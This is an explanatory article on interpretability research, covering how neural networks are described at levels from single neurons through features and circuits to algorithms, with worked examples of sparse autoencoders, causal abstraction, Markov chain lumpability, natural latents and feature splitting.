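# Hierarchical abstraction in neural networks: how high-level descriptions relate to the detail beneath them

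## What are the levels at which a neural network can be described?

Hierarchical abstraction means describing one neural network at several levels of detail and working out how the descriptions fit together. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program performs well, but nobody decides what any single weight is for. Interpretability is the field that tries to work this out afterwards. Its findings range in detail from the value of one number inside the network, to a concept that a pattern of numbers represents, to a chain of such concepts, to a procedure short enough to fit on an index card. The coarser descriptions are easier to use, but they leave things out, and it is often unclear whether the omitted parts mattered.

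David Marr, a British neuroscientist who died in 1980, distinguished three levels at which any information-processing system can be described: what it computes and why, which representations and procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the procedure. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the idea its present form for neural networks in *Zoom In*. They proposed that features are a network's basic units, that weighted connections join features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative and took their examples mainly from one image classifier, InceptionV1.

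### One prompt at four levels

A language model, which is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers have traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 2B process this sentence or a close rewording, so descriptions of the same task exist at every level of detail.

The finest level of description consists only of numbers. The model splits the sentence into tokens, here its eight words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma 2 2B. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which uses neurons to process each position separately. A neuron combines its inputs according to its weights and outputs one number. The list of numbers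 at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

A complete mathematical description of a network explains very little about its behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, observe that one could write out a whole model as a single composite function and still not explain its behaviour in a particular context. Individual numbers are sometimes informative, however. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B whose automatically generated description links it to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. On most of 50 questions asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city,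 such as Dallas, rescaling that neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

Most neurons don't match a single concept as neatly. Olah and colleagues show one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The next level up therefore uses features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a combination of neurons in fixed proportions, that ideally stands for one concept. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) kept 42 influential features of Gemma 2 2B for the Dallas sentence and had a second language model describe each from texts that activate it. One feature responds to Texas and its place names, and another to Dallas. A third responds to small words such as "in" and "from" before a place name and pushes the output towards capital cities. Another responds to "capital" in the financial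 sense, which would be hard to predict from the meaning of the sentence alone. These 42 are a small fraction of the model's features. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing the insides of models, lists 16,384 for a single layer of Gemma.

A circuit describes features together with the connections between them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) mapped a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph, which records how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output. The researchers grouped related features by hand. "Dallas" features strengthen "Texas" features, while "capital" features strengthen a group that favours the names of capital cities. The "Texas" features and the capital-city group both strengthen a group that favours the word "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas"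 features weakened but the capital-city group hardly changed.

Choosing different parts would have given a different circuit. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), the parts are attention heads, which carry information between positions. One path in Gemma links "state" to "containing" and then "containing" to "Dallas". Arora and colleagues built their circuit for Llama from neurons. Automatic tracing returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

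At the coarsest of the four levels, the Dallas sentence needs two lines:

State = the state that contains City
Answer = the capital of State

This is a small causal model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a rule that computes it from other variables. Such a model supports interventions, which a summary of inputs and outputs does not. An intervention overrides a variable's rule with a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. If City stays at Dallas and State is set to California, the two lines give Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues made the corresponding intervention inside Claude. They inhibited the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features that they had found with a sentence about Oakland, and the model's output became "Sacramento".

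The two-line algorithm does not predict the results of some other experiments. On Neuronpedia, suppressing the "capital" group for the same sentence makes the model answer "Texas". Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to that group, because the request for a capital is part of a rule rather than a separate variable. Adding a variable for what the sentence asks about the state would let the algorithm cover this experiment, but would also make it longer.

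### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Features do not come ready-made. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on activations collected from the large one. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, its dictionary. (The Gemma and Claude features above come from transcoders, close relatives that learn to reproduce what an MLP computes.)

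In a toy example, the activation is (2.2, 2.1, 2.0) and the dictionary holds four features. The features are named here for convenience; in practice, people name them afterwards by looking at what activates each one.

The encoder first measures how well the activation matches each feature by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. For "Texas" this gives 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 2.1 + 0 × 2.0 = 3.0. The encoder then subtracts a threshold, here 0.5, and replaces any negative result with zero.

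| Feature | Direction | Match | Match minus 0.5 | Feature value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| capital | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| city | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| sport | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | −0.48 | −0.98 | 0 |

Two of the four features are active. "Texas" and "city" both use the first two numbers, but in different proportions. Sharing numbers in this way lets a dictionary hold more features than an activation has numbers.

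The decoder reconstructs the original vector by multiplying each active feature's direction by its value and adding the results: 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.5, 2.0, 1.5). The original was (2.2, 2.1, 2.0), so the differences are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5. The reconstruction error is the sum of their squares, 0.75.

Training lowers that error plus a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature values times a weight that the researcher chooses. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 4.0 and the total is 4.75. Values of 3.0 for "Texas", 2.0 for "capital" and 0.5 for "city" would reproduce the activation exactly, but their penalty alone is 5.5, so training produces the inexact version. That version omits the weak "city" content, and its values for "Texas" and "capital" are too small.

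Unlike the toy SAE, real SAEs usually have encoder weights separate from the decoder's directions, and they are trained on very large datasets. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) used a billion activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. It builds on a design that enforces sparsity mainly by keeping the k largest feature values and setting the rest to zero. With k = 2, the toy SAE would keep 3.0 and 2.0 at full size and the error would fall to 0.25, but "city" would still be missing. Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct is still part of the network's state but is missing from the list of features, so this is the first point at which detail can be lost in moving from the network's state to higher-level descriptions.

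### Three relations called parent and child

Researchers use the terms "parent" and "child", or "higher level" and "lower level", for at least three relations that have little to do with one another.

Sport is a general concept, and tennis is a specific case of it. Muchane and colleagues require, for example, that an activation that encodes "corgi" also encode "dog". The natural test is to collect texts in which the specific concept is present and check whether the general one is present too.

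Features are parts of a circuit. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues describe a car detector that combines wheels at the bottom of its receptive field with windows at the top. This is an example of what philosophers of science call a mechanism, which Millière and Buckner describe as component parts whose causal interactions and organisation together produce some phenomenon. The natural test of this part-whole relation is to suppress a part and see what happens to the whole.

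Both tests fail if they are swapped. A photograph of a bicycle may well activate wheel features but not the car detector, so "wheel" fails the inclusion test against "car" even though it is part of the car circuit. Similarly, suppressing a tennis feature need not affect a sport feature. That would not be evidence against tennis being a sport, because a network can detect the general concept without computing it from the specific one.

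A network can also be described at the levels of algorithm and implementation. Geiger and colleagues give a small example. The algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and then whether those two answers agree. The implementation is a network of thirteen units: four inputs, two rows of four hidden units, and one output. The variable "the first two inputs are equal" corresponds to a pair of units in the first hidden row. One computes the first input minus the second, the other computes the reverse, and each replaces a negative result with zero. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the pair holds (1, 0). If the inputs are equal, it holds (0, 0). So the variable is true when the two units hold the same value. The second hidden row doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

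An inclusion test would reject this correct description, because the high-level variable is true exactly when both of its low-level units are inactive. Removing a unit is only slightly more informative. Setting the first unit to zero changes the pair when the inputs are 1 and 0, but not when they are 0 and 1. This shows that the unit sometimes matters, but not what the pair represents. The appropriate test is to intervene at both levels, giving the pair the values it would have on equal inputs and setting the variable to true in the algorithm, and then check that the two outputs still correspond.

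Being able to read a variable off a network's activations also doesn't show that the network uses it. A common method, probing, trains a separate classifier to predict some property from the activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to recovering a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. This might be possible with good enough equipment, but the pond still wouldn't be representing the word. A probe that finds "Texas" in an activation for the Dallas sentence shows that the information is there, but interventions are needed to test whether later layers use it.

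Part of the confusion arises because the relations can overlap. InceptionV1 has separate detectors for dog heads facing left and right, and both feed a later detector that responds to either. A left-facing head is a special case of a head, and its detector is also part of the circuit that detects heads. An arrow between the two detectors in a diagram can therefore represent both claims, which need separate tests.

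### How a summary misleads

A higher-level description can go wrong by merging cases that behave differently. In *ADAG*, a system that automatically groups and labels the parts of a circuit, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) often found units that respond to the same input words but push the output in opposite directions. Suppose one "Texas" unit raises the score of "Austin" and another lowers it by as much. Suppressing both together leaves the score unchanged, so the group appears to do nothing, although each unit has an effect. On questions of the Dallas type, when a standard clustering method sorted the units into 16 groups, 14.4% of the pairs within groups had wholly opposed effects. ADAG's own method, which penalises such mixtures, reduced this to 0.1%.

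The two-line algorithm for the Dallas sentence, "the model looks up the state, then its capital", also merges two routes. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude uses both a route through Texas and a shortcut that bypasses the state. Both lead to "Austin" on the ordinary sentence, so the algorithm gives the right answer without distinguishing them. Replacing the model's representation of Texas with one of California should not affect the shortcut. The output did switch to "Sacramento", so the algorithm predicts the top answer in that experiment, but it may not predict how strongly the model still favours "Austin".

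The opposite mistake is to state detail that the component does not hold. The neuron circuit for Llama has a group labelled "Dallas", with two members. According to their automatic descriptions, one responds primarily to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The label fits what the pair contributes when the sentence mentions Dallas. Someone who took it as a description of the neurons themselves would expect them to stay quiet in a sentence about Houston, and would probably be wrong. (The descriptions are machine-made and may have faults of their own.)

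A feature's label can be too broad or too narrow, and correcting one mistake tends to cause the other. If a feature responds only to tennis, "sport" is too broad because the feature is inactive for golf, and "Wimbledon" is too narrow. The instructions that Patel and colleagues wrote for their labelling model guard against both mistakes. The model must separate features that promote a word from features that represent the thing itself, and it must never put features that suppress a concept in the group for that concept. Names should be as specific as the evidence supports, but they must come from the descriptions of a group's members, never from the sentence under study.

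## When does a coarse description stay true once the detail is restored?

A label for a group of parts is safe if the parts behave alike in every way that matters for the label's use. Mathematicians have worked out several exact versions of this condition, mostly for systems other than neural networks. The simplest is for a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state.

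### Merging the states of a Markov chain

A chain with three states, a, b and c, can be simplified by merging a and b into a block A and leaving c alone in a block B. The merged description records only which block the system is in.

Suppose states a and b are merged into block A, state c is in block B, and a and b each move to c with probability 0.2 at each step. The system then moves from A to B with probability 0.2 whether it is in a or b, so the merged description has a single true transition rate. It gives the same forecasts of the next block as the full chain, even though it doesn't record which state within A the system is in.

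Now suppose b moves to c with probability 0.6, while a still does so with probability 0.2. The probability of leaving A then depends on how the system divides its time in A between a and b. If it spends half that time in each, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. If it spends 90% of that time in a, the probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. Someone who knows only that the system is in A can't determine the probability that it will leave.

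The rate out of A can change over time, so measuring it once isn't enough. Suppose that many copies of the system start evenly split between a and b, and that each stays where it is until it moves to c, with the copies in b leaving faster. After one step, two thirds of the copies still in A are in a, and the rate out of A has fallen from 0.4 to 0.33. After another step it is 0.28. The merged description doesn't capture this change, because it describes all the remaining copies only as being in A.

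The general condition is lumpability. A division of the states into blocks is lumpable if, for any two blocks, every state in the first has the same total probability of moving into the second, even if the states differ in where within that block they tend to go. If the condition fails, one can split the block that violates it, add a variable that tracks the mix of states inside it, or accept some error.

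### Agreement under interventions

Lumpability covers a system that nobody interferes with. Interpretability researchers also change a network's internal state, and a summary that works for the undisturbed network may fail when they do. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested the idea with diets that changed it. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. The current consensus is that LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it. A diet can raise the total through either, so "raise total cholesterol" covers interventions with opposite effects. A circuit diagram has the same problem if it merges a unit that promotes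 "Austin" with one that suppresses it.

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition that rules out such summaries, which they call an exact transformation. It relates a detailed causal model to a coarser one through two functions. The first, written τ, converts each low-level state into a high-level state. The second, written ω, converts each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level intervention. The coarser model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

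τ(outcome of i in the low-level model) = outcome of ω(i) in the high-level model.

The left side of the equation is the result of intervening on the details, letting the system run and then summarising the outcome. The right side is the result of summarising the intervention first and then carrying it out in the coarser model. The two results must be the same or, if the models involve chance, have the same probability distribution.

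Averages provide a small example with two inputs and two outputs. The first input adds 1 times its value to the first output and 2 times its value to the second. The second input adds 3 times its value to the first output and nothing to the second. The multipliers for each input add up to 3, so the average output is always 3 times the average input. Inputs of (4, 0) give outputs of (4, 8), and inputs of (0, 4) give (12, 0). In both cases, the average input is 2 and the average output is 6.

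If the second input also contributed 2 times its value to the second output, (0, 4) would give (12, 8). The average output would be 10 instead of 6, although the average input is still 2. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that averaging works for linear models of any size if every input has the same total effect. These equal totals play the same role as the equal probabilities of leaving a block in the Markov chain.

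Exactness also depends on which interventions are allowed. The averaging result holds for interventions that set all the inputs, all the outputs, or both. If someone sets only the first input to 0, the average input can still vary with the second, so the intervention doesn't correspond to any setting of the average. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that each of their exact transformations would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions.

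The function ω must meet two further requirements. Every high-level intervention needs at least one low-level counterpart, since otherwise nobody could carry it out. And if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, their high-level counterparts must be related in the same way. Suppose, for example, that the high-level variable is the sum of two low-level variables, the first of which is always 1 unless someone changes it. Setting the second to 0 fixes the sum at 1. An experimenter can then set the first variable to 0 as well, without undoing anything. In the coarser model, this means changing the sum from 1 to 0, which overrides the earlier intervention, so the two interventions can be combined in the detailed model but not in the coarser one.

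Composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation. For example, if a description in terms of features is an exact transformation of the neurons, and a circuit is an exact transformation of the features, then the circuit is an exact transformation of the neurons. Researchers could therefore, in principle, check a hierarchy of descriptions one step at a time.

### One block of parts for each variable

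Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformation is too permissive, because two unrelated models, such as one of the weather and one of an election, can each count as a summary of the other. This can happen when neither model allows interventions and each has a single fixed starting condition, so that each has only one possible outcome. If τ sends every state of the first model to the outcome of the second, and a similar function does the same in the other direction, the equation holds both ways.

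Successive versions of the definition add requirements. The equation must hold for every starting condition, however unlikely. The function from low-level to high-level states must determine which interventions correspond, so researchers can't pair them by hand. Every high-level state must have at least one low-level counterpart. The strictest version, constructive abstraction, also requires the high-level model to support every intervention on its variables, and it assigns a separate block of low-level variables to each high-level variable. An alignment map computes each high-level variable's value using only its block. The description leaves out low-level variables that belong to no block. The definition doesn't limit how complicated an alignment map may be, which causes problems when researchers are free to search for one.

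One of Beckers and Halpern's examples is a referendum with 99 voters in three groups of 33. The low-level model records every vote. The high-level model records how many people in each group voted for the proposition and which side won. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to fixing that group's count in the high-level model, but fixing a single vote has no high-level counterpart because it leaves the count undetermined.

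In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level variables are an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the high-level variables are its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. The low-level variables can't be divided into separate blocks because mass contributes to both energies. Changing the mass alone changes both, by amounts that depend on the velocity and height. Beckers and Halpern still accept the energies as a weaker kind of abstraction, provided that interventions set all three low-level variables together.

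Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that any alignment of this kind can be built from three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. They illustrate the third with an example from philosophy, a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Crimson and scarlet have the same effect on the bird, so merging them into "red" loses nothing needed to predict its pecking. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) gives a similar condition for merging levels of a treatment, such as two doses of a drug. Each individual must have the same outcome at both levels, and it isn't enough for the averages to match.

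Simplifying a network can easily merge values that should stay separate. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. Its three hidden units compute x − y, y − x and x + y, replacing any negative result with zero, and the output is half their sum. For x = 7 and y = 4, the units hold 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. To simplify the network, they drop the third unit and let the output rule add x and y directly. They then merge the first two units into a pair and reduce that pair to a yes-or-no variable that records whether x is at least as large as y. The resulting algorithm outputs x if x is at least as large as y, and otherwise outputs y.

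Geiger and colleagues present this algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network. It gives the right output for every pair of inputs but fails under some interventions. For example, we can run the network on the inputs 1 and 8 but set the pair of units to (3, 0), their values for the inputs 7 and 4. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. The network then outputs half of 3 + 0 + 9, which is 6. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm sets its variable to "yes", so the algorithm outputs x, which is 1. The values (3, 0) and (6, 0) both count as "yes" but affect the output differently, just as a and b left their block at different rates. The version that keeps the pair's numbers correctly predicts 6.

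### Measuring how far a summary is off

Useful summaries usually fail these exact tests. The main example in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) is a climate model that reduces detailed maps of wind speed and sea surface temperature over the Pacific to a few large-scale states, one of which corresponds to El Niño. The reduced model is informative about causes, but its predictions only approximate what happens in the detailed model.

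Their definition keeps the two routes and measures the gap between them. After choosing a distance between high-level states, one compares the two routes for every allowed intervention and starting condition, and takes the largest distance. If that distance is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α. If the error is zero, the abstraction is exact.

The largest distance can be a harsh measure because it counts even unlikely ways of carrying out an intervention. In theory, one could heat a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but real heaters have fans that spread the warm air. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average error, which weights each low-level way of carrying out an intervention by its probability. Another variant measures how often the error exceeds a chosen limit.

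Which summary is best can depend on how error is measured. In the second Markov chain, the true rates were 0.2 from a and 0.6 from b. A summary that uses 0.4 for the whole block is off by 0.2 in either state, while one that uses 0.2 is correct in a and off by 0.4 in b. Using 0.4 therefore gives the smaller worst-case error. But if the system is in a 90% of the time, using 0.2 gives an average error of 0.04, compared with 0.2 for the other summary. Researchers also choose how to measure the distance between states. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a researcher who doesn't care about a person's height and so gives errors in height no weight.

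An average error also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Geiger and colleagues consider a summary of addition that rounds both numbers down to a multiple of ten before adding them. For 17 + 15, it gives 10 + 10 = 20, while the true sum of 32 rounds down to 30. The summary is right in 55% of cases and off by ten in the rest, so its average error is 4.5. A summary that was slightly wrong most of the time could have the same average.

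When descriptions are stacked, the bound on the total error depends on the level at which the approximation is made. Suppose a high-level model is an exact abstraction of a low-level system. If another high-level model is always within α of the first, it is also within α of the low-level system. If the approximation is made at the low level instead, the bound becomes k times α, where k measures how much the step up to the high-level description can magnify a low-level difference, and may be large. A sparse autoencoder makes its approximation at the low level, when it reconstructs an activation imperfectly. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that a circuit built from the autoencoder's features is nearly right, because the circuit's behaviour may depend heavily on what the reconstruction leaves out.

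### Which changes of coordinates keep the blocks intact?

Constructive abstraction takes the low-level variables as given. In a trained network these variables are partly arbitrary, because two networks can hold the same information in different coordinates, much as two maps of one city can use different grids. For some kinds of model, mathematicians have proved that training recovers the right groups of coordinates, called blocks, but leaves the coordinates inside each block undetermined. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked whether causal claims about the blocks still hold despite this uncertainty. They proved exactly which changes of coordinates preserve every constructive abstraction built on a fixed set of blocks.

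A change of coordinates here means any reversible recoding of the system's states. It always preserves exactness if we also recode the interventions, since only the names have changed. It preserves constructive abstraction only if each high-level variable still depends on a single block, and setting a block to a fixed value in the old coordinates still sets a block to a fixed value in the new ones.

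A system with two variables shows how both requirements can fail. X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1, each forms its own block, and the high-level variables Z₁ and Z₂ copy them. The recoding replaces X₁ with Y₁, the exclusive or (XOR) of X₁ and X₂, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. It leaves the second variable unchanged, so Y₂ = X₂.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
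| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row has a different pair of Y values, so the recoding is reversible. Recovering Z₁, which equals X₁, requires both Y₁ and Y₂, because X₁ is 1 exactly when they differ. Recovering Z₂ also requires Y₂, so the two high-level variables can no longer have separate blocks.

In the two rows where X₁ is 0, Y₁ equals Y₂. In the new coordinates, setting X₁ to 0 therefore copies the current value of Y₂ into Y₁ instead of setting Y₁ to a constant.

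Zaghw and colleagues prove that, in the general case, a recoding preserves every constructive abstraction on the given blocks if and only if it consists of a reversible change inside each block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates. The reordering may only exchange coordinates that have the same possible values, and the blocks must be updated to match the coordinates' new positions.

If a recoding only reorders the blocks and changes the contents within each one, the old abstraction still holds, because one can undo both changes and then apply the old alignment map. To prove the converse, Zaghw and colleagues consider the abstraction that discards nothing, in which each high-level variable is the complete content of one block. If this abstraction survives a recoding, each old block must be recoverable from a single new block, so the recoding can't have mixed the blocks.

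A recoding that mixes blocks must break at least one abstraction, but it can leave a particular one intact. Suppose four variables with values 0 or 1 are grouped into the blocks (X₁, X₂) and (X₃, X₄), and each high-level variable records whether the two variables in its block differ. A recoding that flips both X₁ and X₂ whenever X₃ is 1 mixes the blocks, because the new first block depends partly on the second. But flipping both variables doesn't change whether they differ, so this abstraction still holds.

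Setting one coordinate inside a block can have different effects in networks that encode the same information differently. Suppose a block in one network holds the values (3, 1), and another network stores their sum and difference, (4, 2). Setting the first coordinate to 0 gives (0, 1) in the first network. In the second, it makes the sum 0 and leaves the difference at 2, which corresponds to (1, −1) in the first network's coordinates. Setting the whole block avoids this mismatch, because (0, 1) in the first network translates into a sum of 1 and a difference of −1 in the second. Whole blocks are therefore the stable units of intervention, since the effect of editing one coordinate depends on the coding that training happened to produce.

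Even with whole blocks, a high-level intervention usually doesn't determine a single block value, because many may correspond to the same high-level value. One therefore needs a rule for choosing among them. In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues chose the value closest to the block's current one. They generated data from two pairs of numbers and trained autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input), each with two blocks of two coordinates. They edited a block in one autoencoder to change one number in a pair, then translated the edit to separately trained autoencoders.

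Of ten such autoencoders, four reconstructed the data well enough to use. After the translated edits, their outputs differed from the correct ones by at most 1.2% of the data's total variance, compared with about 0.8% for ordinary reconstruction. The conditions were favourable because the autoencoders' design matched how the data was generated, and the researchers used known values of the underlying numbers to fit the alignment maps. The theorem assumes that the blocks and an exact abstraction are already known, and finding them in a real network remains an open problem.

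### When can two observers translate each other's summaries?

Two observers may agree about what they can observe and still explain it with different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one observer's concept is guaranteed to be expressible in terms of the other's. Their examples are people from different cultures, successive scientific theories, and humans and AI systems.

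In their setting, two observers assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each observer explains the observations with a latent, a variable that neither observer sees directly. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Anything that one observation reveals about the other is already in the latent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

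Suppose two cards each have two symbols. One coin flip decides the first symbol on both cards, and a separate flip for each card decides its second symbol. The shared first symbol is a natural latent because either card reveals it (redundancy) and it accounts for everything the cards have in common (mediation). If the latent also includes the first card's second symbol, it still satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because the second card doesn't reveal that symbol. A constant latent satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because it doesn't explain why the first symbols match.

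If one observer's latent is the shared symbol, any latent the other observer uses will determine it, as long as that latent satisfies mediation. For example, the other observer's latent might consist of the shared symbol and a private one. Ignoring the private symbol would then recover the first observer's latent, but translation in the opposite direction would fail because the shared symbol doesn't determine the private one.

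Wentworth and Lorell proved that natural latents are the only ones with this guarantee. Any latent that satisfies mediation must contain everything the two observations share, and redundancy makes a natural latent part of what they share. Conversely, the other observer could use X₁ or X₂ as a latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. A latent that is translatable in every case must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Two natural latents for the same observations therefore contain the same information.

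The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

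Temperature is a more familiar case. Any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are nearly independent given that temperature. Some Markov chains also have approximate natural latents. If one aspect of the state almost never changes while the rest gets thoroughly shuffled, an early state and a much later one have almost nothing in common except that aspect.

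The guarantee assumes that the observers agree on the probabilities and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. It also assumes that the other observer's latent fully explains, at least approximately, how the two observations are related. A natural latent may not exist. The theorem covers only prediction, so it doesn't establish that changing a natural latent inside a network would change the network's behaviour.

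### Adequate for which questions?

Whether a summary is adequate depends on its intended use. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) builds this into its definition by giving each model a set of queries, such as what the output would be if someone set a certain variable. An abstraction pairs high-level queries with low-level ones. For each pair, summarising the input and then answering the high-level query must give the same result as answering the low-level query and then summarising the answer. The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine, to express this condition as a natural transformation. Exact transformations and constructive abstractions are both special cases of this definition.

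The pairing can run in either direction. An upward abstraction starts from a specific low-level intervention, such as setting a block to (3, 0), and finds its high-level counterpart. A downward abstraction starts from a high-level query, such as the effect of setting a variable to some value, and finds the block to set. Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward direction is more fundamental, although most earlier definitions run upward.

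They also define a stricter relation, which requires not only matching answers to queries but also that each rule of the high-level model match a particular arrangement of low-level rules. For the two-line algorithm that completes the sentence about Dallas, the step from city to state would need its own counterpart inside the network. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet this standard.

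Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, measures how much a summary "leaks" by comparing the true answer to a query with the answer one would give knowing only the summary and assuming as little as possible about everything else. The score is the average difference over a chosen set of queries, so it depends on which queries are chosen. For example, a frictionless plane is a false description of every real surface, but it can still predict the motion of a sliding object well if friction has little effect. It doesn't help with questions about the object's temperature.

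Only special kinds of system have a summary that answers every possible query perfectly. But if the only query has the same answer whatever the system does, every summary gets a perfect score. A good score is therefore hard to interpret unless you know which queries were used.

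## What happens to a broad feature when the dictionary gets larger?

Researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before training it. A small dictionary may contain one feature for punctuation. A larger one, as *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, may have separate features for question marks, full stops and commas, and none for punctuation in general. Researchers call this replacement of a broad feature by narrower ones feature splitting. Experiments suggest that splitting is not the only change, so a larger dictionary does not simply show the same concepts in finer detail.

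### One base64 feature becomes three

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first reported splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model. One concept they found was base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64 text, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

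In the middle dictionary, one of the three features responded mainly to letters in base64 strings and another to digits. The third was harder to explain until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces. It detects base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers hadn't been looking for this distinction, and nothing in the 512-feature dictionary indicated it.

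The narrower features also promote different next words. A feature in the smallest dictionary responds to "the" in mathematical prose and promotes general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". One of the features it splits into responds to "the" in writing about machine learning and promotes "dataset" and "classifier". But the relationships between features across dictionaries don't form a tree, because features from the smaller dictionary sometimes merged as well as split.

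Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set by merging similar members. If so, the choice of dictionary size would not matter much.

### Why training favours narrow features

Suppose a network's activation at a comma has two parts, one shared by all punctuation marks and one specific to commas. The parts are at right angles, and each has size 1. A "punctuation" feature and a "comma" feature can reproduce this activation with a value of 1 each, so the sparsity penalty, which adds up the values, is 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two parts reproduces it equally well with a value of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41.

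The same holds for full stops and question marks. Three combined features can therefore cover all three marks, with a penalty of 1.41 each time a mark appears. Keeping the general feature would take four features and raise the penalty to 2. If there is room for only one feature, training favours a feature close to the shared part, because it helps with all three marks. SAEs that limit the number of active features similarly favour combined features, since each takes up one place instead of two.

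Dorrell (2026) argues more generally, in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, that a dictionary can't be optimal if it has separate features for "dog" and "labrador" and "labrador" is active only when "dog" is. Some small change to the features would lower the training loss. Training can remove the overlap by replacing the pair with features that are never active together, such as one for each breed. Dorrell concludes that splitting isn't evidence that networks lack hierarchies, since this training objective would split a hierarchy even if the network had one.

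The theory also predicts that splitting continues as the dictionary grows. Whenever two features are active on the same activation, replacing them with a single feature pointing at that activation would lower the training loss. With an unlimited dictionary, training could give every activation its own feature, although activations that lie in the same direction from a common starting point can share one. These results describe ideal solutions, which real SAEs only approximate. Dorrell checked 3,700 features of an SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and found no pair that violated the conditions for an optimum on text like its training data, though some pairs did on French text and computer code.

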